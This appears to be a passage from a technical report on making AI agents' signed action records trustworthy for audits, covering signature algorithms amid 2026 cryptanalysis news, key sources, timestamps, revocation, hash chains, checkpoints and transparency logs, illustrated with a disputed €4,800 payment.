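| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | no |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | no |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | no |

With an ML-DSA-65 signature, one of Sello's 467-byte records would grow to about 3,700 bytes. Storing 100,000 records would take 370 megabytes instead of 47, which is a nuisance for a small device but not for a company's archive.

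### AI results on short RSA keys, and P versus NP

AI systems produced several results in 2026 that concern cryptography, with very different consequences for signed records.

Two results concern short RSA keys. In September, an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. These results give an operator a reason to retire any remaining 1024-bit keys, but they do not affect Ed25519.

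As of early December, it was unknown whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Signatures are easy to check, so a fast general method for solving such problems would make them easy to forge under every scheme. But a proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular scheme is secure.

### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-DSA relies on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier, reviewed them the same day. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm needs "vastly more computation" against ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Anthropic reported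 no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

The algorithm does reduce the benefit of longer keys. If NIST's standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than researchers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will ever make the standards in use easier to break. It still recommends moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break the schemes they would replace with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. Ryan (2026) likewise wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

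Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a less established lattice scheme that is a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature schemes. A researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to cut HAWK's effective key size in half and published code that demonstrates the attack.

### Doubts about 256-bit curves

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. The same day, the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

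The NSA advisory is especially important for signed agent records because the discoveries behind it may concern Ed25519. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA tells operators to look for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It does not list RSA, and it names 3072-bit RSA and P-384 as the minimum for root keys. Valsorda also reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, which the NSA does not mention.

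The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA presents it as examples of algorithms outside its approved suites, so Ed25519 could have appeared on it without any new discovery. Other public hints point in different directions. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of them:

- Bruce Schneier, a security expert, said that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.
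- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories.

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) agrees with Valsorda about P-256 but points out that no public paper explains what has happened to it or to elliptic curves in general. By 7 December neither the government nor the AI companies had named an affected algorithm.

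The most specific account is a rumour, reported by Cook (2026) in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, that a new algorithm reduces the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3 bits. A 256-bit curve would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack would take roughly nine trillion times less work. P-384 would fall to 128 bits, the level previously expected of P-256. Cook estimates that an attack on a 256-bit curve would cost around $100 million, within a range of $10 million to $1 billion, and explains that cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when it is weaker than they had believed, even if attacks remain very expensive.

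If the rumour and Cook's estimates are right, nobody would break a key just to add Keller's name to a €4,800 payment. But an attacker who recovered the operator's private key could forge any record signed with it, so the company should compare the cost of breaking the key with the value of everything it protects.

### Changing the signature scheme

Valsorda recommends ML-DSA for signatures, with 3072-bit RSA or P-384 as temporary substitutes where ML-DSA is not yet available. Of the algorithms Farley lists for records, only ML-DSA-65 fits this recommendation, because Ed25519 and ES256 both use 256-bit curves. An operator can switch to ML-DSA-65 in the middle of a chain, because Farley allows records with different algorithms in one chain and verifiers check each record with the algorithm specified in that record.

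Signing new records with ML-DSA is not enough. As Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only when a verifier no longer accepts any vulnerable key. If the company trusts both the operator's new ML-DSA key and its old Ed25519 key, someone who has broken the old key can use it to sign a forged record. The company therefore has to stop accepting new records signed with the old key and treat old records separately.

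CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support, which for ML-DSA would be ML-DSA-87 rather than the ML-DSA-65 that Farley recommends. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A record with both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA-87 signature would need 4,691 bytes for them. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger would have to break both schemes. Farley's envelope has room for only one signature, so a hybrid would require extending the format.

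NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition to them, starting with high-risk systems. According to Soghoian, NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older schemes, but did not say whether the undisclosed discoveries affect P-256 or any other particular algorithm.

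## Establishing who signed and when

A valid signature links a record only to a private key, however strong the algorithm. To hold the operator to its September record, the company must also use evidence from outside the record to show that the key belonged to the operator and that the signature existed before the dispute began.

### Public keys inside the record

A forger can put their own public key in a record and sign the record with the matching private key, so a verifier that relies on the embedded key will accept the forgery. Including the public key in the signed bytes does not help, because the signature then covers the forger's key too.

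An embedded key still has some uses. If two records verify under the same key, the same key holder signed both, even if nobody knows who that is. A verifier that already trusts several keys can also use the embedded key to identify which of them to check the signature against.

The formats handle keys in four ways:

| Format | What the record carries | Covered by the signature | What the verifier must do |
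|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | key identifier | yes, through a matching field in the payload | get the key from outside |
| Sahu | public key | no | compare it with a trust anchor |
| Mih | public key | yes | pass it to the calling program, which decides |
| Msebenzi | key identifier and a hash of the key | yes | get the key from outside and compare the hash |

A verifier that follows Farley cannot complete the check without an outside key. Farley lets software accept embedded keys during a transition, but only if the user turns this on and sees a warning, and a later release must remove the option. The recommended identifier contains only the first 12 characters of the encoded key, or about 70 bits, which is enough to look up the key but cannot replace it.

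Sahu has the verifier check the signature with the embedded key and, in the last step, compare that key with the trust anchor. A program that completes both steps is as safe as one that follows Farley. But if a programmer leaves out the last step, the program will accept every forgery, and tests with genuine records will not reveal the mistake.

Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, calls the embedded key a "self-attested signer identifier". The operator's name is ordinary text in the record, so a forger can write any name and sign the record with a new key. In Mih's format, the program that calls the verifier must decide whether the key may sign for that operator. A "valid" result therefore means less than it does in Farley's format, and a company that uses both should not treat the two results alike.

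In Msebenzi's format, the signed bytes include a thumbprint, which is a hash of the public key. Before checking the signature, the verifier compares the thumbprint with the key it has obtained. This is meant to guard against someone replacing the key where the operator publishes it, but an attacker who can replace the key and re-sign the records can also write the matching thumbprint. A key that the company already has does protect against this. Msebenzi acknowledges that without such a key, VALID means only that the records are consistent under whatever key the verifier received, and requires the verifier to report which key it used and where that key came from.

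### Where to get the key

The company can pin the operator's key, which means storing the exact public key in its own system, for example by copying it from the contract. It then does not have to trust anyone else's website or database. But someone has to update the copy whenever the operator changes its key, which is impractical for a company that deals with hundreds of services.

The operator can also publish a key set, a file of its current keys kept at a fixed address on its own website. The company then relies on the web's certificate system to connect it to the right site, and on whoever controls the site. The operator could still replace or delete a key in October, so the company should save a dated copy of the key set when it receives its first record.

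In Msebenzi's format, the record can name the address of the key set. An attacker could use an address in an unverified record to make the verifier contact a machine inside the company's own network. Msebenzi therefore requires an encrypted connection to a public address, allows only one redirect within the same site, and limits the response size and waiting time. If the key set is unavailable, the verifier must return UNVERIFIABLE and not try another source.

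A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The company then does not have to check each key itself, but it has to trust the authority to have checked the name. An ordinary website certificate confirms only that its holder controls a domain, not that the holder is the firm named in the contract.

A registry is a list of keys and their owners that a third party maintains. In Sello, Figuera's protocol in which the service signs, the registry is a signed file that links each key identifier to a service and its public key. Whoever runs the registry could list a false key for the bank and then forge the bank's records. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects to move to certificates that rely on an existing login account. The company would then also have to trust the login provider. In an agent-record draft filed with the IETF,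 a registry keeps its entries in an append-only log, and independent witnesses countersign the log's state. The witnesses can expose a registry that rewrites its log, but they do not establish that a key belongs to the bank.

Farley ranks a key set fetched over an authenticated connection above a pinned key. That order suits a verifier that deals with many operators and needs their current keys. In the payment dispute, the company should rank the pinned key first, because the operator can edit its own website but not the company's copy of the contract.

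### The time in the record

Because the signer sets the `time` field, Msebenzi forbids verifiers to use it as evidence of when an action occurred or to order records. They check only that the times do not run backwards by more than a set tolerance. An operator that rebuilds its log in October can easily pass this check with September times.

IETF's *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), a draft format for logs on devices such as robots, adds a field for rating the clock's reliability, from "unknown" to "externally synchronised". Operators can use it to report that a clock was unreliable, but a dishonest operator can choose the best rating. A security chip that holds the key can show which device signed, but not when, because it will also sign a history that the operator made up afterwards.

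### Showing that a record existed by a certain time

A timestamp token provides a date from outside the operator's systems. The operator's software sends a digest of the record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the record itself. The token can be accurate to the second or better, according to a draft filed with the IETF (2026). The company has to trust the authority's key and clock, and trust the authority not to backdate tokens for the operator.

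A token dates only what its digest covers. Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, in *RFC 9921*, an internet standard for putting tokens into COSE messages, define two methods:

- The software signs the record and then gets a token for the signature. The token shows that the signature existed by that time.
- The software gets a token for the content, adds it to the message and then signs both. The token shows that the content existed by that time, but the signature is later.

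A verifier that confuses the two can misdate a signature. Suppose an employee without access to the key writes a false record in September and gets a token for its content. In October the employee steals the key and signs the record. A verifier that treats the token's date as the signing date will conclude that the operator signed in September. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this mistake can lead verifiers to accept signatures created after the operator has revoked the key.

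Among the agent formats, Sahu's and Farley's include the signature in the digest that links a record to the next one, so a token for that digest also dates the signature. Msebenzi's link and the identifier that Mih registers in a transparency log both leave out the signature, so a token or log entry for either dates only the content. With Msebenzi's format, the operator can instead get a token for a complete checkpoint, including its signature.

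Sahu's format links the records, so one token for the newest record also dates all the earlier ones. To prove that an earlier record is connected to the newest, the operator must keep every record between them.

A transparency log also gives each entry a time. Fassbender (2026) points out in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* that this time comes from the log itself, so the same operator manages both the evidence and its dates. Fassbender proposes putting a digest into the Bitcoin blockchain. A server combines many digests into one hash and includes it in a Bitcoin transaction, and each participant receives the hashes needed to connect its own digest to the block. This avoids relying on a single authority's clock, but a digest usually takes hours to reach a block. Fassbender then recommends waiting for five more blocks, which takes about 50 minutes. Such a proof could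 show that the payment record existed by the evening of 14 September, but not that it existed by 09:13.

### Bracketing a signature between two times

A token gives only the latest possible time of signing. The operator might have signed the record weeks earlier, for instance by preparing "approved" records before there were any payments. To rule this out, the operator can include in the signed bytes a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as a number from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The number could go into `params` in Sahu's format, or into the extra `nonce` field that Farley allows.

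Suppose the following happened on 14 September:

| Time (UTC) | Event | How the company knows the time |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:00 | the beacon publishes a number | from the beacon |
| 09:12:30 | the agent pays the supplier | only from the operator's record |
| 09:12:31 | the operator signs the record, which contains the number | not directly |
| 09:12:40 | the authority issues a token for the whole signed record | from the token |

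The company can conclude that

09:12:00 ≤ time of signing ≤ 09:12:40.

If the authority's clock is accurate only to within a second, the upper limit becomes 09:12:41. The company also has to trust that the beacon does not release its numbers early.

Both limits are necessary. An operator that signs a new version in October can copy the beacon's September number, because old numbers stay public, but the new token will have an October date. An operator that signed in August can get a token in September, but its record will not contain the September number.

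In the dispute, this evidence would show that `approved_by` was already in the record on 14 September, but not when the payment was made. If the agent had paid the supplier on 11 September without approval, the operator could obtain Keller's approval on the 14th, write a record with that day's date as the time of payment, and sign it within the same 40 seconds. The operator could also sign a record of a payment that was made two days later or never made. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds that even the order of entries on a blockchain may reflect fees and delays rather than the order of events. The company needs evidence from the bank to date the payment.

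### When someone steals the key

A thief who copies the operator's private key in October can sign a record dated 14 September, and it will look the same as a genuine one. The company then has to either reject every record signed with that key and lose the genuine ones, or accept them all along with the thief's forgeries.

Farley recommends that operators publish each key's validity dates, but does not specify which time the verifier should check against them. If the verifier uses the time in the record, someone who has stolen the key can simply enter a date within the validity period. The dates provide protection only if the verifier checks them against a time from outside the record, such as the time in a token.

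An operator that regrets a genuine record could also claim that a thief signed it with a stolen key. A token that dates the signature to before the alleged theft would refute the claim.

Sello handles stolen keys by using the transparency log's time rather than the time in the record. The registry lists each revoked key with a `revoked_at` time. The verifier rejects a record signed with that key if the log added the record at or after `revoked_at`.

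Suppose a thief copies the bank's key at 02:00 on 20 September. The bank notices on 24 September, and the registry sets `revoked_at` to 09:00 that day. The log contains four records:

| Record | Signer | Date in the record | Time in the log | Result using the date in the record | Result under Sello's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bank | 14 September | 14 September, 09:13 | accept | accept |
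| B | thief | 14 September | 22 September, 14:00 | accept | accept |
| C | bank | 23 September | 23 September, 10:00 | accept | accept |
| D | thief | 14 September | 24 September, 15:00 | accept | reject |

Sello's rule accepts both genuine records and rejects D, but it also accepts the forged record B. The thief had 103 hours between the theft and the revocation, and Figuera acknowledges that records from such a period remain exposed. A verifier can also miss a recent revocation because its copy of the registry may be up to 24 hours old. If the company checked D on the evening of 24 September with that morning's copy, it would accept D. The company should therefore check important records again a day later.

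The registry could set `revoked_at` to the estimated time of the theft. The verifier would then reject B, but it would also reject C, which the bank would have to sign again with a new key. A dishonest bank could disown genuine records by claiming an early theft, so the registry should ask for evidence of when the theft happened.

The company could also reject any record that reached the log much later than its stated time. With a limit of one hour, B would fail because it reached the log eight days after its stated date. The thief could still forge a record dated 22 September, but could not rewrite the payment of the 14th. The limit would occasionally reject genuine records, because Sello lets a service answer the agent before submitting the record, and a network failure could delay the submission.

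Using the log's time for revocation, which Figuera presents as new, applies an older idea. Birkholz and colleagues describe "long-term signatures", where a token from a time-stamping authority shows that the signature existed while the signer's certificate was still valid. Sello takes the time from a log instead, so its revocation rule is only as reliable as the log's clock.

### Changing keys without losing old records

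Operators also replace keys that nobody has stolen, a practice called rotation. If the operator destroys the old private key, a later thief cannot use it to forge records. But the company still needs the old public key to check the records it already has. Sello gives each new key a new identifier and keeps the old public keys in the registry. Msebenzi recommends that operators keep publishing each old public key for as long as anyone may need it to check records.

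The operator has a reason to ignore this advice if the old records are unfavourable. If it deletes the old key from its website, a verifier that relies on the site will report the records as UNVERIFIABLE. Msebenzi forbids verifiers to accept them just because an earlier check succeeded. The company can avoid this by configuring its verifier to use a copy of the key that it saved itself.

Rotating the signing key does not break the chain between records, because the links depend on hashes, not keys. In Mih's format, the operator's name and the record's identifier also stay the same when the key changes, which makes it easier to follow an operator's records over several years. The verifier still has to check separately that each key belonged to that operator.

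### Why age matters for permission but not for an audit

Farley recommends that verifiers reject a record more than 24 hours old when someone presents it as a current permission. Suppose a payment system requires a record with the decision "allow" before it releases money. Without an age limit, an attacker could present a genuine "allow" record from last month to trigger another payment. The limit reduces this risk, but an attacker can still reuse a record within 24 hours. If a system needs stronger protection, Farley suggests adding a unique value to each record. The system would have to store the values it has received and reject repeats.

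The same age limit would make no sense in an audit, because the company checks the September record in October and the limit would reject it along with almost everything else in the archive. Msebenzi pointed this out in an earlier revision of Farley's draft. In the August revision, Farley advises against applying the limit to archived records and asks the verifier to report the record's age instead.

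### Renewing timestamps

A timestamp token is itself a signed message, so it loses its value if someone can forge the authority's signature. To preserve the proof of when the record was signed, the company can get a second token before the first one becomes unreliable. The second token has to cover the record, its signature and the first token.

Suppose the authority signed the September 2026 token with 3072-bit RSA, and in March 2030 the company gets a second token from an authority that uses ML-DSA. In 2035 a quantum computer breaks RSA. An auditor in 2040 can reason as follows:

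1. The second token is still secure, so the first token already existed in March 2030.
2. Nobody could forge the authority's RSA signature in March 2030, so the first token is genuine.
3. The record and its signature therefore existed in September 2026.

If the company waited until 2036, the argument would fail at step 2, because someone could have forged the first token after the break. The same reasoning applies to the signature on the record. Because of doubts about 256-bit curves, a company with Ed25519 records has good reason to get tokens for them now, from an authority that does not use such a curve.

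If SHA-256 becomes weak, someone could create a different record with the same digest, so a new token for the old digest is not enough. While SHA-256 is still secure, the company has to hash the original records again with a stronger function and get a token for the new digests.

An authority may also close. Fassbender explains that tokens issued before an orderly closure remain valid, but if the authority's certificate is revoked because its key was stolen, earlier tokens become invalid too. To check a token, an auditor needs the authority's certificates and revocation lists. These may disappear from the web, so the company should store them with the record, the token and its copy of the operator's public key.

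A Bitcoin proof can serve as a backup because it depends on hashes and the block history rather than on an authority's signature. The delay of a few hours hardly matters for a record that is already years old. But the verifier needs block data that it has validated itself. The reference verifier that Fassbender publishes gets its data from a single website, so its result is "unverifiable" under the draft's rules. A company can avoid this problem by storing the block headers and checking them itself. At 80 bytes each, all the headers since 2009 take up less than 100 megabytes.

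## Detecting missing records and conflicting histories

Keys and timestamps help the company judge the records it has, but they do not reveal records the operator has withheld. For example, in October the operator might hand over a September log that leaves out an objection from Keller. Linking the records by their hashes exposes many such omissions, but it does not expose the easiest one, which is dropping records from the end of the log.

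### A chain of five records

Suppose the operator's log contains five records. Each record after the first includes the hash of the one before it in its signed bytes:

| Record | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | payment of €300 | none |
| 2 | payment of €4,800, no approver | H(record 1) |
| 3 | payment of €650 | H(record 2) |
| 4 | payment of €90 | H(record 3) |
| 5 | Keller objects to the €4,800 payment | H(record 4) |

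An employee who can edit the file but cannot use the signing key tries four changes:

| Change | Signatures | Links |
|---|---|---|
| add an approver to record 2 | record 2 fails | record 3 no longer matches |
| delete record 3 | all valid | record 4 no longer matches |
| swap records 2 and 3 | all valid | records 2, 3 and 4 no longer match |
| delete record 5 | all valid | all match |

If record 3 is missing, the verifier finds record 2 directly before record 4, which contains a hash that doesn't match record 2. But no other record contains the hash of record 5, so deleting it leaves a valid chain of four. The employee could also delete everything after record 1. Msebenzi forbids verifiers from accepting an empty file, but a file with one record left can still be VALID.

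Deleting records from the start of a log is harder. Sahu forbids a link in the first record, so record 2, which contains one, cannot take the place of record 1. Msebenzi requires the first record to contain a special starting value, which record 2 would not have.

The operator can also withhold a whole chain. In Msebenzi's format, each session has its own chain, whose starting value depends only on the format version and the session identifier, so the company cannot tell from one session that another took place. Sahu recommends a separate log for each signer, because two programs that write to one log at the same time can both link to the same earlier record and break the chain without tampering. The company should therefore require the operator to number its sessions and list its signers.

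### What the link covers

The three formats compute the link from different bytes:

- Sahu: SHA-256(the previous line exactly as sent)
- Farley: SHA-256(JCS(the previous record, including its signature))
- Msebenzi: SHA-256(JCS(the previous record without its signature))

Sahu's method needs no canonicalization, so two programs that write numbers differently still compute the same links, but any reformatting breaks the chain.

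The formats also differ when the operator signs an old record again. Farley includes the signature in the link so that re-signing the same payload, for instance after a key change, is visible in the chain. With the key identifiers Farley recommends, a new key would change the link anyway, because the payload contains an identifier derived from the key. Including the signature makes a difference if the operator gives the new key the old identifier.

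Msebenzi leaves the signature out of the link so that a harmless change in the signature's encoding cannot break the chain. A new key still changes the link, because the signed content includes the key's thumbprint. Records in the older version 0 lack the thumbprint, so an operator could publish a new key under the old identifier and re-sign a whole version 0 chain without changing any link.

Signing the same record again with the same key normally gives the same Ed25519 signature. An operator that ignores the rule for choosing *r* can make a second valid signature, and Msebenzi's links do not reveal it. The fields are identical in both versions, so this matters only to someone who stored the original signature.

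| What happens to record 2 | Sahu | Farley | Msebenzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone changes a signed field | link breaks | link breaks | link breaks |
| a database reorders the fields | link breaks | link holds | link holds |
| the operator signs it with a new key | link breaks | link breaks | link breaks, except in version 0 if the new key has the old identifier |
| the operator makes a second signature with the same key | link breaks | link breaks | link holds |

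All programs that write or check a log must agree on which fields go into the hash that links each record to the next. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a draft for logs of high-risk AI systems, excludes the name of the signature algorithm from the hash in one passage and includes it in another. A program that follows one passage will report broken links in an unaltered log written by a program that follows the other.

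### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a signed statement of how many records a chain holds and what its last hash is. In the example, it would contain the number 5 and the hash of record 5. If someone deletes record 5, the verifier counts four records and computes the hash of record 4, and neither value matches the checkpoint.

Msebenzi lets the operator put a checkpoint at the end of the records file. This can catch an accidental loss, but Farley points out that a checkpoint stored with the records is "deletable by whoever deletes the receipts". If an employee deletes both record 5 and the checkpoint, the verifier will report the remaining four records as VALID because the checkpoint is optional. An operator with the key could also sign a new checkpoint for those four records.

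A checkpoint protects the company once it is stored where the operator cannot change it, such as the company's own mailbox. Under Farley's rules, a verifier without such a checkpoint must not report the records as complete.

Records made since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. If the company receives a checkpoint every evening at 18:00, the operator has almost nine hours to remove or rewrite the record of a payment made at 09:12. Yamakawa requires operators to register a hash of their records with an outside service daily at the middle of three levels and hourly at the highest.

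A timestamp token does not solve the problem if only the operator has it. The operator could present its checkpoint from 13 September with a genuine token and hide all later checkpoints. The company needs to receive each checkpoint on a fixed schedule, even on days without records, so it notices when one is missing.

### Two histories under one key

An operator can also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. This is equivocation. Here record 2 names Keller as the approver, and record 2′ has no approver:

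```
shown to the company:   1 - 2  - 3  - 4  - 5
shown to the auditor:   1 - 2' - 3' - 4' - 5'
```

The operator has signed every record in both chains and a checkpoint for each chain. Neither the company nor the auditor can find anything wrong with its own copy. If they compare checkpoints, they will see the same session and count but different last hashes. Only someone with the operator's key could have signed both, so the two checkpoints together prove equivocation.

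If the auditor's chain has eight records and the company's checkpoint covers the first five, they can check for conflicting histories by comparing the hash of the auditor's fifth record with the checkpoint. To do this, they must know about each other and exchange what they have. Parties who have never met can check the same public log instead.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, so that outsiders can check the log without downloading all of it. Each entry has a leaf hash, and each pair of hashes has a parent:

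- *L*ᵢ = H(00 ‖ entry *i*)
- N(*a*, *b*) = H(01 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

The prefixes 00 and 01 are single bytes. Without them, someone could pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry. For five entries the tree is:

```
A = N(L1, L2)
B = N(L3, L4)
C = N(A, B)
root = N(C, L5)
```

The log signs the number of entries and the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3 it consists of *L*₄, *A* and *L*₅. The company computes *L*₃ from its own copy of the entry, then *B*, *C* and the root, and compares the result with the signed root. A proof needs at most one hash per level of the tree. A million entries fit in a tree of height 20 (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of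 3 kilobytes. With a simple hash chain, connecting the first record to the last requires every record in between.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all the old entries in the same order. Suppose the company stored the root *C* when the log had four entries. The log now has five, and its operator supplies *L*₅. The company computes N(*C*, *L*₅) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had removed entry 2, it could not supply a hash that leads from *C* to the new root unless it found a collision. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

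The log's operator could still sign conflicting trees, one for the company and another for the auditor. Independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The company accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If *q* out of *n* witnesses must sign a tree, any two groups of signers share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If three out of five must sign, two groups may share only one witness, so one dishonest witness could be enough to get two conflicting trees signed. If four out of five must sign, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest.

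Monitors, unlike witnesses, read the log's entries and look for any that should not be there. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of the Go programming language, whose log lists the digest of every published module. An attacker who releases a malicious version cannot hide its entry. Similarly, if the company accepts only logged records, a thief with the operator's key has to publish any forgery where the operator can find it.

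### SCITT and Rekor

SCITT became an internet standard in June 2026 with RFC 9943. The document, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describes how a service registers signed statements:

1. The service checks the signature on the statement.
2. It applies its published registration policy.
3. It adds the statement to its log.
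4. It returns a signed proof of registration.

SCITT calls this proof a receipt, which is confusing because many agent formats use the same word for the record itself. The company can check the proof without contacting the service. The statement may be encrypted or contain only a hash, so the operator does not have to disclose the payment.

SCITT requires the log to be append-only and to have a single history, but leaves the method to each service. Services must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. An inclusion proof alone would not show the company that the auditor sees the same log. The company should therefore either choose a service that offers consistency proofs or replay the whole log.

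Rekor is a public log run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version in October 2025. The log takes a few seconds to return an inclusion proof, which users should store with the record. Three of the changes affect agent records:

- The log no longer returns signed timestamps. Farley's description of Rekor relies on them, so an operator that uses the new version has to get a token from a separate authority.
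- Sigstore has removed the search index and plans a new one whose answers users can verify.
- Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one, so the company may have to search several logs.

*Rekor v2*, Sigstore's announcement of the test version, listed built-in witnessing among the major changes. In October 2025, Sigstore still had not added it but promised to do so soon.

### Anchoring in a blockchain

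An operator can also put the root of a Merkle tree into a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that links records in a hash chain, groups them into trees and anchors each root this way. Anchoring runs in the background to avoid slowing down the agent, so the newest records are unprotected until their root is anchored. The design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because some events may never reach the recorder.

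Even though everyone sees the same blockchain, an operator can anchor the roots of two different histories in it, then direct the company to one and the auditor to the other. To prevent this, the parties have to agree on a single account from which the operator will anchor its roots, then check every transaction from that account. Brömme adds that a compromised recorder could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

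### Gaps that a log leaves open

If a company finds no record of an objection from Keller in a well-run log, it still cannot conclude that Keller never objected. The record could be missing for three reasons.

A record may be missing because the action was never recorded, either because the agent used a channel that the recording software does not cover or because the software failed. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, places recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 17 disappears, the gap between 16 and 18 is visible. But an action that bypasses the recorders never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. For software failures, Msebenzi requires the recording program to report that it could not write a record. The operator decides whether the agent may continue.

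The company can detect only some of the records that an operator fails to submit. If the operator withholds the third of five records, the company can see that record 4 links to a record missing from the log, but if the operator withholds the fifth, the company sees no gap. Regular checkpoints reduce this risk, but the operator could also keep a separate chain that it never submits.

**The log did not return the record.** An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log, but it doesn't show that the log returned every matching entry. A log that holds twenty of the company's records could return ten, each with a valid proof. Figuera points out that this can happen without bad intent, because the search index may be incomplete or the company may query the wrong log.

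Figuera suggests three remedies for this last problem. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete for a tree of a certain size. If the company later found another matching entry in that tree, it could prove the statement false. The company could also download the entire log and search it. A million of Sello's 467-byte records would take up 467 megabytes. Or the service could submit each record to several logs, so that hiding a record would require all of them to withhold it. Sello's first version includes none of these remedies, and Figuera says that it does not prove completeness.

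### The completeness invariant

Yamakawa's draft, which expired on 28 August 2026, makes a stronger promise. It requires software to record each attempt before its outcome, and defines a "completeness invariant":

attempts = successes + denials + errors.

The draft also requires every outcome to refer to its attempt and every attempt to have exactly one outcome, because the totals of attempts and outcomes could still match if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. Yamakawa calls this a mathematical guarantee that prevents selective logging.

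Suppose the agent attempts five payments and all succeed. If the operator leaves out one outcome, the verifier finds five attempts and four outcomes. If the operator also leaves out the corresponding attempt, the verifier finds four of each and the counts match. An operator that never writes either record, or removes both before anchoring them, therefore passes the test.

The operator can also record a successful payment as an error. Yamakawa acknowledges both tricks in the draft's security section and recommends comparing the records with other logs, such as those of web requests, but the operator usually controls those too. Yamakawa also claims in that section that anchoring makes it infeasible to present a consistent subset of events if any are missing, but this is true only of events that the operator has already anchored.

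The rule can produce a false record by itself. Verifiers allow 60 seconds by default, and at most 300, for an outcome. After that, the software may add an artificial timeout error to keep the totals equal. If the bank confirms the €4,800 payment ten minutes later, the log will already contain an error for it, and adding the success would give the attempt two outcomes.

The invariant helps an honest operator find crashes and lost messages, but it cannot show that the operator recorded every attempt.

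### Comparing the log with an independent list

To find actions missing from the log, the company needs a second list to compare it with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires anyone testing a claim that a log is complete to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write. That record must come from a point that every relevant action has to pass through, such as a mail gateway for emails. In Zhao's example, the agent's operator also runs the gateway. The company suspects the operator, so it needs a list from someone else.

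The company can check for missing payment records by comparing the log with its bank statement. If the statement lists twelve payments by the agent and the log contains eleven, a record is missing. The comparison fails if the agent can also pay from an account the company does not know about. It also does not reveal missing records of other events, such as Keller's objection.

Zhao also distinguishes between refuting a claim and supporting it. Suppose the operator says that Keller approved every payment above €1,000. One such payment shown to lack Keller's approval refutes the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the company would need evidence that it has seen every such payment and that Keller approved each one. If the company relies on the absence of an approval record to refute the claim, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.

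### Should an external log be required?

Sahu keeps external logs optional so that auditors can check records offline and without trusting a log. Sahu still requires operators that need to detect truncation to store some evidence outside the chain. Msebenzi also lets operators decide whether to use a log, but forbids them to describe a logged record as attested by a third party, because the log has no information about the action.

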